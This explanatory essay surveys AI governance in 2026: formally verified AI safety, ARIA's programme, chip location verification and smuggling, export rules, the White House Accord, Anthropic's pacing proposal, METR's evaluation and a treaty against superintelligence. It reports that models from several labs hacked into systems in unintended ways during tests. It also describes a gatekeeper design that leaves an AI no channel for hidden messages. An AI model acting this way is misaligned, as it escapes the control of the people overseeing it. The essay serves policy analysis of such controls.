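Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Somebody would also have to measure the body's starting conditions. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

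Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She mainly argues that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The warehouse model is vague about people in the same way. She argues that scientists could rule out infection by a virus by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus in, it can't infect anyone.

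Ammann admits that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. The test also leaves gaps, since someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, as Dickson had mentioned. A reader of Dickson's essay defended a more modest goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. That seems much more achievable, but it wouldn't stop someone from making a new pathogen.

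Ammann considers the method a good fit for electricity grids and supply chains, but a poor fit for chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. One critic who replied to her still called it "risible" to claim that cautious models could be both correct and useful. Another respondent asked how anyone would build such a model of human psychology, given that Ammann wants to use the method on AI that might be able to manipulate people. Part of her answer is to keep people from talking to the AI. The AI would work only on problems where the verifier can prove that an answer is both correct and the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or decline, leaving it no way to send a hidden message.

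Most of this disagreement is about how much a system can still do under a cautious model. Keeping a gap of 5.2 metres may be fine in a large warehouse, but a car that has to keep a gap of 25 metres is useless in town. Most of Ammann's examples are closer to the warehouse, and Dickson's are closer to the car in town. Dalrymple and colleagues rightly point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes developers write them down where the public can challenge them.

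Dickson's last objection is that even with a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser, a buyer can't tell whether their machine is the one the proof describes or one with a secret back door. He thinks proofs would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Ammann instead proposes cryptographic certificates and tamper-resistant hardware. These would probably reduce the need for inspectors, but someone would still have to check the factory that makes the hardware. The certificates might also let an AI company prove that it had stayed under an agreed limit on computing power without revealing what it was running.

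### ARIA changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

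In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI for the job. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were likely to acquire the necessary skills soon. He had expected to select none of the teams that applied. ARIA put the £18 million towards tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

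Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. The programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. A gatekeeper protects the public only if the developers of dangerous AI use one, which ARIA can't make them do, whereas verified software protects whoever installs it, whatever other people do. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control now use.

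ARIA said it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, so the change doesn't prove Dickson right. ARIA still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices before or after the programme ends in late 2027. But it has started with cybersecurity, where a model comes closest to matching the real system. An earlier US military programme showed that verified software could withstand determined attackers, even on a helicopter. Software security can still depend on the physical world, though. Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips.

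### What a theorem prover can't find out

The mathematics has become much less of an obstacle. Ammann reported in early 2025 that AI's success rate on one set of formal problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers have checked some of those proofs. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but had doubts about modelling and specification. Ammann also wrote in a 2026 thesis that as proofs scale up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

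According to the thesis, it may not be feasible to find an ordinary proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable, so ARIA is looking at certificates that AI can learn to produce and a simple program can check. For the warehouse robot, though, nearly all the remaining difficulty is outside the mathematics. A robot that never touches anyone while moving could still push a shelf onto someone or park in front of the fire exit. AI can suggest cases like these, but people have to decide which risks are acceptable.

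Someone also has to collect the facts that go into the model. One ARIA-funded team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to help model them. In the warehouse, a theorem can't be used to detect oil on the floor or a visitor without a tag. As proofs become easier to produce, owners have more reason to install the sensors and impose the rules that make a proof apply. An employer can also use the tags that keep the robot away from workers to see how long each of them spent in the toilet. The robot only needs to detect that somebody is there, so the tags could be anonymous and the system could delete their readings within seconds. But a verifier would check for these protections only if someone had included them in the specification.

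## Chips and data centres that report on their use

Tegmark and Omohundro would have powerful chips run only programs that have a safety proof. Governments are starting with the much simpler task of finding out where the chips are. By early December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring location checks on advanced AI chips sold abroad. Researchers have also proposed ways to identify who is using a chip, measure how much computing it does, determine what kind of work it is doing, and stop it from running without permission. They call any of these functions a hardware-enabled mechanism if it is built into the chip or its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip.

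### Why governments start with chips

Chips, unlike trained models, can't be copied and sent abroad in minutes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why compute, the processing power behind AI, is easier to control than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and the operations that chips perform can be counted.

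A handful of companies also dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML makes machines that TSMC needs. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023. Rules that apply only to those chips would not affect the ones in phones, cars and washing machines.

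Large AI training sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A leading developer may train a model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can draw up to 700 watts, so the chips alone could draw 70 megawatts. By contrast, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Someone reading electricity meters would easily find the first site but might well overlook the second. Meter readings also don't show whether a site is training AI or running a climate simulation, and Ansari notes that nobody has published figures on how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

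Governments already use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate, but they don't measure it themselves. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order required reports on models above 10²⁶ until a new order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that both relied on companies to report their own figures. The thresholds also go out of date quickly. Training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, so it grows tenfold in about 20 months. Raising the European threshold to 10²⁶, as some researchers recommend, would therefore delay the problem by less than two years.

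### From location to permission

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms and rates each as currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no new research), requiring research and development, or speculative. The table lists mechanisms roughly from least to most intrusive. The ratings are Ansari's, except the one for location.

| What an authority learns or controls | How | State of development |
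|---|---|---|
| Where a chip is | Inspections or timed signals | In use: a tool from Nvidia covers over 100,000 chips |
| Who is using it | Cloud companies check their customers | Near-term |
| How much computing it does | Cloud companies' billing records | Currently deployable |
| How much computing it does | Meters built into the chip | Requires research and development |
| What kind of work it does | Software that classifies jobs by their use of power and networks | Currently deployable if the cloud company cooperates, near-term if users try to evade it |
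| Whether it may run at all | Licences that the chip needs in order to work | Among the least mature |

### How a reply time becomes a distance

Ping-based location verification estimates where a chip is from the time signals take to travel between it and trusted servers. It has three steps:

1. A server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that never leaves it, and sends back the signature.
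3. The server stops the clock, checks the signature and calculates how far away the chip could be.

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a server messages a chip and gets a reply 5 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres away. Suppose a company buys chips for a data centre in Singapore, where the server is also located. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away in southern China, would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, so a 5-millisecond reply shows that the chip is not there.

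Delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Busy networks, indirect cable routes and slow equipment all add time, and a smuggler can add more, but nobody can make a signal arrive before it has covered the distance. If a chip that really is in Singapore takes 30 milliseconds to reply, the reply shows only that it is within 3,000 kilometres of the server, a range that includes Shenzhen. Such a slow reply neither suggests smuggling nor rules it out. The server can try a hundred times and keep the fastest reply, because a single fast reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby.

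The calculation assumes a maximum signal speed. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, so a cautious regulator would use that figure, which raises the 500 kilometres to 750. Signing the number also takes time, and each millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the estimate if the regulator uses the speed for fibre. If the regulator subtracted a standard allowance for signing, smugglers who found a way to sign faster than the allowance could make their chips seem nearer than they were.

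Borders make this harder. To prove that it hasn't crossed a border 100 kilometres away, a chip has to sign and return its reply within 1 millisecond, even if the server is next door. Regulators would therefore need servers close to many data centres, and the servers would have to be where the regulators think they are.

The regulator also has to trust the key. If a smuggler extracts it from a chip and puts it in a cheap device in Singapore, the device can respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. If the random numbers are predictable, the smuggler doesn't even need the key, because the chip can sign them in advance. Relaying messages to Shenzhen and back doesn't help the smuggler, since the signal still has to make the whole trip. Finally, somebody has to keep accurate records of which key belongs to which chip and where that chip is supposed to be.

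A smuggler's simplest option is to stop the chip from replying. A silent chip may be in Shenzhen, but it may also be broken, switched off or behind a strict firewall. Suppose a regulator checks a million chips, including 5,000 smuggled ones that don't reply. If 2% of the other chips don't reply either, 24,900 chips are silent, and about 20% of them have been smuggled. Inspecting a silent chip is then 40 times as likely to uncover smuggling as inspecting a chip picked at random. But somebody still has to make the visits, and about four in five would be to honest owners.

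### Ten million simulated scenarios

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about his study with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Chips often pass from the designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the buyer, and each sale is a chance to divert them.

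Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled, because researchers have to estimate the number from the cases that came to light. Finding 50,000 smuggled chips would imply a total of 100,000 if half of all smuggled chips went undetected, or 500,000 if 90% did.

The CSET team compared five methods of checking where chips are:

- inspectors visit the site
- owners mail chips in for inspection
- owners show the chips on video
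- owners use inventory software
- owners or regulators use geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, estimates based on nearby networks, and timed signals

The team required each method to give verifiable and accurate results, to be secure, and to be repeatable by regulators. Only site inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. None of the other methods was secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

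The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods that passed. Inspections found no more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any scenario, which fits the fact that sending a signal is much cheaper than sending a person. This is a strong result about relative cost, but it comes from simulations rather than a scheme that smugglers have tried to beat.

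CSET says timed signals have serious limitations and wants inspectors to follow up on the results. It expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and to force smugglers to spend money on evasion. Feldgoise said this could deter some smuggling, but it is impossible to know how much. He also thinks enforcement should aim to disrupt large smuggling rings, since stopping all smuggling would be impossible.

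### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks. By late 2026 it was one of three chip bills that Congress might add to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Reuters reported in *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) that Congress had become more likely to act after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Huang told the Senate that he hadn't believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information.

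On December 3, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach three bills to the defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Faisal (2026) wrote a day later, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that the text of the defence bill had not been released but might be within days. One of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, concerns what happens to a chip after it leaves the United States. The other two would restrict sales of chips and of the machines that make them.

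The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show, as reliably as practicable, whether somebody had illegally diverted the chip. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Faisal says the bill that Scott approved requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

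Inventory software is one of the methods that CSET considers insecure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) also lists companies' own attestations among the options. Unless the final text rules out methods that smugglers can get around, the Commerce Department could accept one. CSET recommends allowing, at first, any method that meets all four criteria.

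Some critics want a stronger law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so a dishonest company could prepare for them. This is a good objection, because the incriminating evidence in a smuggling case is usually an empty rack, and a company with enough warning could fill it with borrowed chips. Inspectors could prevent that by checking each chip's key as well as counting the chips. Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, also thinks the deadlines are far too long, but notes that they are upper limits, so the department could act sooner.

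The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they never put that in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to questions about this, and Foster has an interest in persuading people that the tracking is feasible.

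Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On November 30, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It estimates location partly from signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers over 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. Its use so far also shows only that location checks work with customers who cooperate, which is an easier test than customers who want to cheat.

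Huang no longer disputes that smuggling is a problem. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told senators on December 3 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argued that no company could stop this alone and called for a partnership with government. The testimony didn't mention the Chip Security Act.

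Location checks help the United States enforce a ban on selling chips to certain buyers. They don't make any AI system behave better, so they improve safety only if the ban does. Someone who thinks the ban is a mistake has little reason to want the checks, even if they are cheap and private.

### The right building and the wrong customer

A chip can be where it should be and still do work for someone who isn't allowed to buy it. A Chinese company that can't import advanced chips might rent them in a Malaysian data centre, where they would pass every location check. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that it said aims to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

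The rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip power used in US export rules. That is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of what a leading developer might use to train a model. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

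To comply, a data centre's operator has to know who its customers are and who ultimately owns them, much as banks have long had to make "know your customer" checks. Ansari considers these checks technically simple for one cloud company but hard to coordinate across several, since a customer rejected by one company can split the work among others. The new rule adds up the compute of data centres that operate as one system. But a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay under the limit at every one, if those operators had no other customers from the listed countries.

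The ten operators could catch this customer by sharing their records, but a shared database would also let each of them, and anyone who hacked it, see what the others' customers were renting. Cloud companies could limit this exposure by checking only large customers. Ansari describes a proposal for them to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A student who rents eight chips for a weekend would stay far below the threshold and wouldn't have to provide identification.

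Export controls do burden honest businesses. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some US-based companies. Martin (2026) spoke to Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Rudometkin supported the aim but said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He also worried about "vilifying an entire region".

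Better location checks might reduce that burden. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if chip owners could prove where their chips were, governments would have less reason to extend export controls to third countries. Rudometkin said his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped customers get approval. A company in Malaysia may have to accept location checks to buy chips at all, and that may be a fairly light requirement.

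### Counting the work and guessing what it is

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, how long they use them and how the chips are connected, because they need it for billing. Ansari rates such records as ready for use, but they don't cover companies that own their chips, and they can't show what the chips were used for.

Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. But when training is rare, most of a classifier's alarms can be false. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so 84% of its alarms would be false. False alarms would be much less of a problem in a data centre that mostly trains AI. Nobody has systematically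 tested how well classifiers work when customers disguise their jobs.

Meters inside the chips would also cover companies that own their hardware. Ansari compares three designs:

- **Thousands of small blocks.** Each block controls some of the chip's essential circuits and has its own allowance of operations, which falls as the chip works. With fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Defeating one block isn't enough, but all of them are physically exposed.
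- **One guard processor.** A separate processor in a tamper-proof case monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but the whole scheme fails if somebody breaks into it. Nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.
- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations to help engineers find faults. Using those counters would cost the least, but users can reach them through the firmware, and their designers never meant them to withstand cheating.

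Ansari suggests using the existing counters where cloud companies cooperate and developing the guard processor for cases that need more assurance. There is no working prototype of an on-chip meter for governance. One estimate that Ansari cites allows 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the world's chips have meters. If work started now, enough chips would have them between 2032 and 2034.

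### Chips that need permission

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. The small blocks described above could enforce this by stopping the chip when its allowance runs out. A smuggler can block a kill switch's shutdown command by unplugging the network cable, but a licence expires whether or not the chip is connected.

For the same reason, licensing is riskier for honest owners. If the licensing office goes bankrupt, loses its keys or has a dispute with the owner's government, the chips stop working even if nobody attacks them. A hospital that relied on them would need spare licences or other chips.

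O'Gara and colleagues also discuss a narrower control, limiting how many chips can work together. Training a leading model takes many chips with fast connections between them. If chips encrypted their connections and connected only to approved chips, a regulator could cap the size of a cluster without stopping any individual chip. The encryption would also help protect the model from theft during training. The cap wouldn't stop someone from running a dangerous model small enough for the permitted cluster.

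### The backdoor dispute

The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that on-chip inspection amounts to a mandated vulnerability. A chip that lets a regulator see what it is running has to contain a way in, and a thief with the regulator's key could use it too. Engineers can repair an ordinary security flaw, but the law would forbid them to repair this one. Nvidia also argued in 2025 against building backdoors or kill switches into chips.

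Location checks, workload inspection and remote disabling need different kinds of access, though opponents often group them together. A location check needs a key that signs random numbers. It doesn't have to read the chip's memory, and a chip that fails the check can keep working. An attacker who defeats the check can hide a chip, or perhaps find out where a company keeps its hardware. An attacker who defeats an inspection system might steal an AI model worth billions of dollars, and one who controls a shutdown system could stop a bank's computers. Ball's argument is therefore strong against inspection, and similar reasoning applies to remote shutdown, but the argument is much weaker against a simple location check.

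Supporters sometimes combine reporting on chips with controlling them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments could use reliable location reports to deactivate chips in countries under export controls. If a location check runs in firmware, an update could also give it new functions, so an owner who accepts the check has to trust whoever controls the updates. Makers could reduce this risk by building the check permanently into the hardware, but then they couldn't correct its mistakes.

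O'Gara and colleagues recognise that careless designs could give governments a new means of surveillance and help them suppress legitimate activities. They propose that chips produce reports that outsiders can verify without seeing the underlying work. If a developer had to show that a training run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, each chip could sign its own count, and a trusted processor could add up the counts and report only whether the total was under the limit. The regulator would learn nothing about the data, the code or the model. O'Gara and colleagues hope that auditors could also test a model this way without getting access to it.

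Some designs also try to make the trusted parts easier to check. The guard processor proposal recommends basing the processor on open-source security designs, which independent experts can examine for hidden functions. As with Dickson's DNA synthesiser, a buyer would still have to confirm that the factory built the published design.

Reports that protect privacy can give the regulator less assurance. A report from one cluster doesn't reveal a second cluster that nobody declared, and a total count of operations doesn't show what they were for. A regulator unsure about either would have reason to ask for more detail. A law could limit such requests by specifying exactly what a chip may report and requiring a new vote to add anything. The definition in the March version of the Chip Security Act covers only whether a chip has been illegally diverted, but it leaves the choice of mechanism to the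 Commerce Department. Congress could settle much of the dispute by explicitly excluding workload inspection and remote disabling.

### What better chips would not fix

No chip can withstand every attack by a government that owns it and has a good laboratory. Ansari thinks hardware should be expected to reveal tampering, as seals do for international nuclear inspectors, rather than to provide perfect protection. This works if there is still time to act once the tampering is discovered. It could be enough for a training run that lasts months, but it would do little good if somebody stole a finished model and used it the same day.

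Ansari lists more efficient algorithms among the main threats to governing compute. If the compute needed for the same results halved each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need less than 10²⁵ in four years, and would drop below the European threshold without becoming any less dangerous. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more universities and small companies. Companies also sometimes connect large numbers of gaming chips to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms, and a rule that covered gaming chips would apply to hardware that people keep at home.

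Developers may also spread training over many smaller sites. These sites would be harder to find from their power use, and splitting up the training would make classifiers less accurate. The narrow supply chain that makes controls possible may not last either. Ansari warns that the opportunity is shrinking while the most ambitious mechanisms are still years away. Strict controls could make it shrink faster by giving other countries a reason to build their own chips.

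Ansari's list of threats also includes sovereignty. A government may reasonably object to running its hospitals, universities or army on chips that another country can monitor or switch off. Engineers can show such a government how the mechanism works and limit what it reports, but they can't tell it whether the United States will still be renewing the licences in five years.

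## Agreements that limit hardware, research and private life

A chip can report its location, but finding out whether a company tests its models honestly or what its researchers will try next requires inspecting companies and people. Proposals for such inspection range from six companies hiring auditors to everyone on Earth wearing a camera.

### Auditors whom the companies choose

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor. A committee of independent directors receives the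 reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Its closest provision to a prohibition is that companies should ensure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, as models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently done during tests. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

In December, the six companies agreed to deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and will have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. Each company will write its own standards. Auditors may therefore be hired a month before the standards exist, and nobody has set a date for them to finish their work.

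An auditor also has a reason not to upset the company paying for the audit. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but the law specifies what company accounts must contain, and regulators can punish auditors who approve false ones. The Accord has neither safeguard. But it doesn't restrict the public's freedom, and even a friendly auditor might have noticed the open internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

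### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to go much further. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to bring this about. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

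Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises most of the plan's provisions:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, without waiting until they sold it.
- Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would check models for dangers such as help with biological attacks. The government could block a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees.
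- An agency would hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without safeguards to match.

Companies would also have to wait before using a new model to help build its successor, so that AI doesn't improve itself faster than people can follow. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. If a company produced a new model every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 8%, and a 90-day wait by at most 49%. The real slowdown would be smaller because the previous model could keep helping during the wait.

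Parekh says the combined powers come close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. That is more intrusive than blocking a release, because officials would forbid an experiment before anyone knew its result. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Still, very few companies run such experiments. The plan wouldn't require ordinary users to identify themselves or give up any privacy, though employees would lose some if evaluators could read their messages.

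Amodei's agency would need enough skilled staff to use its powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different proposal, which requires a government evaluation before release but lets developers go ahead if the evaluators miss a deadline. That requirement can hold back a release only if the evaluators finish on time. Amodei's agency would also have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and how to test for them. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has worked out what "pacing" would mean in practice.

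Amodei's model for the evaluators is bank supervision, which shows that access isn't enough either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its own supervisors had already identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

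David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. Sacks claims that rules Anthropic can easily afford to follow would burden its smaller rivals.

David Sacks objects particularly to regulating every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that this is about a hundredth of what leading models use, so the rules would reach developers of much weaker systems. A rough calculation supports his argument. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million. Many startups could afford that,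 but they might not be able to afford a permanent compliance department.

The best reply is that a law can exempt small companies directly. Quartz (2026) reports that under the framework Anthropic published in June, the rules would apply only if the developer also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A startup with a $14 million model would be exempt. But Sacks said the draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The reply therefore holds only if Congress keeps the financial test and raises its limits as the industry grows.

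Amodei's November plan also relies less on compute thresholds, because he now prefers limits based on what a model can do. A waiting period would mostly slow companies near the frontier, because only they have models that can do much to build a successor. Anthropic could benefit from a law that also makes the public safer, so its motives don't determine whether the law would work.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Amodei wants both. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Liability gives developers a reason to take care without any official deciding what they may build. But it works poorly for a disaster that would cost more than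 the company could pay.

Other critics think Anthropic has too much influence for nearly the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages recklessness. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. That question is harder for defenders of the Accord to answer than for defenders of a law that an independent agency enforces.

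### What METR saw and what it could publish

Anthropic has already let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, use internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

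Outsiders could hardly have established this from released models, which come out months after the work that produced them. In a separate review that month, METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator with access can correct what a company reports about itself, which is a strong argument for having such an evaluator.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers can see METR's conclusion but can't check much of the reasoning behind it, so they have to trust METR's judgement and independence. The redactions may be entirely justified, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of measuring it, but readers couldn't easily tell if Anthropic were hiding something embarrassing instead.

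A regulator could read the unredacted version and decide which redactions were necessary. Amodei's plan allows for this by having companies share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. Even then, inspectors would know only about the projects and records they could access. METR's estimate also covers tasks with clear measures of success, but research often depends on choosing the right problem, which is harder to score.

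### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think inspecting companies would not prevent catastrophe while those companies race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop the race. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned large training runs and dangerous research until people knew how to proceed safely. People could keep using existing AI that was safe.

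The treaty's hardware limits apply to amounts of computing that are tiny by the standards of a leading developer:

| Activity | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Owning AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | The owner registers them and keeps them in a facility that inspectors monitor |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The developer declares the training and accepts monitoring |
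| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, so the registration rule would apply to university departments and small companies, but not to ordinary households. The ceiling on training is about a thousandth of the 10²⁷ operations that EconoTimes gives for leading models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, used about 3 × 10²³ operations and would have been legal. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 20 times the ceiling, according to outside estimates.

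The two limits are meant to reinforce each other. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. It would reach 10²² in only 18 days, so inspectors could easily miss training that the treaty requires people to declare. Ten hidden clusters of this size working together could reach the ceiling in six months if their owners found an efficient way to divide the work.

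Each government would enforce the ban within its borders, and an international technical body would verify compliance by tracking chips and inspecting sites. Countries that suspected a violation could demand an inspection. If someone still tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with measures as extreme as sabotage or military attacks on data centres. Scher and colleagues accept these measures because they think a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, leaving no chance to learn from the mistake. Someone who considers that outcome very unlikely would see the permission to attack as a new reason for countries to go to war.

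### Forbidden research

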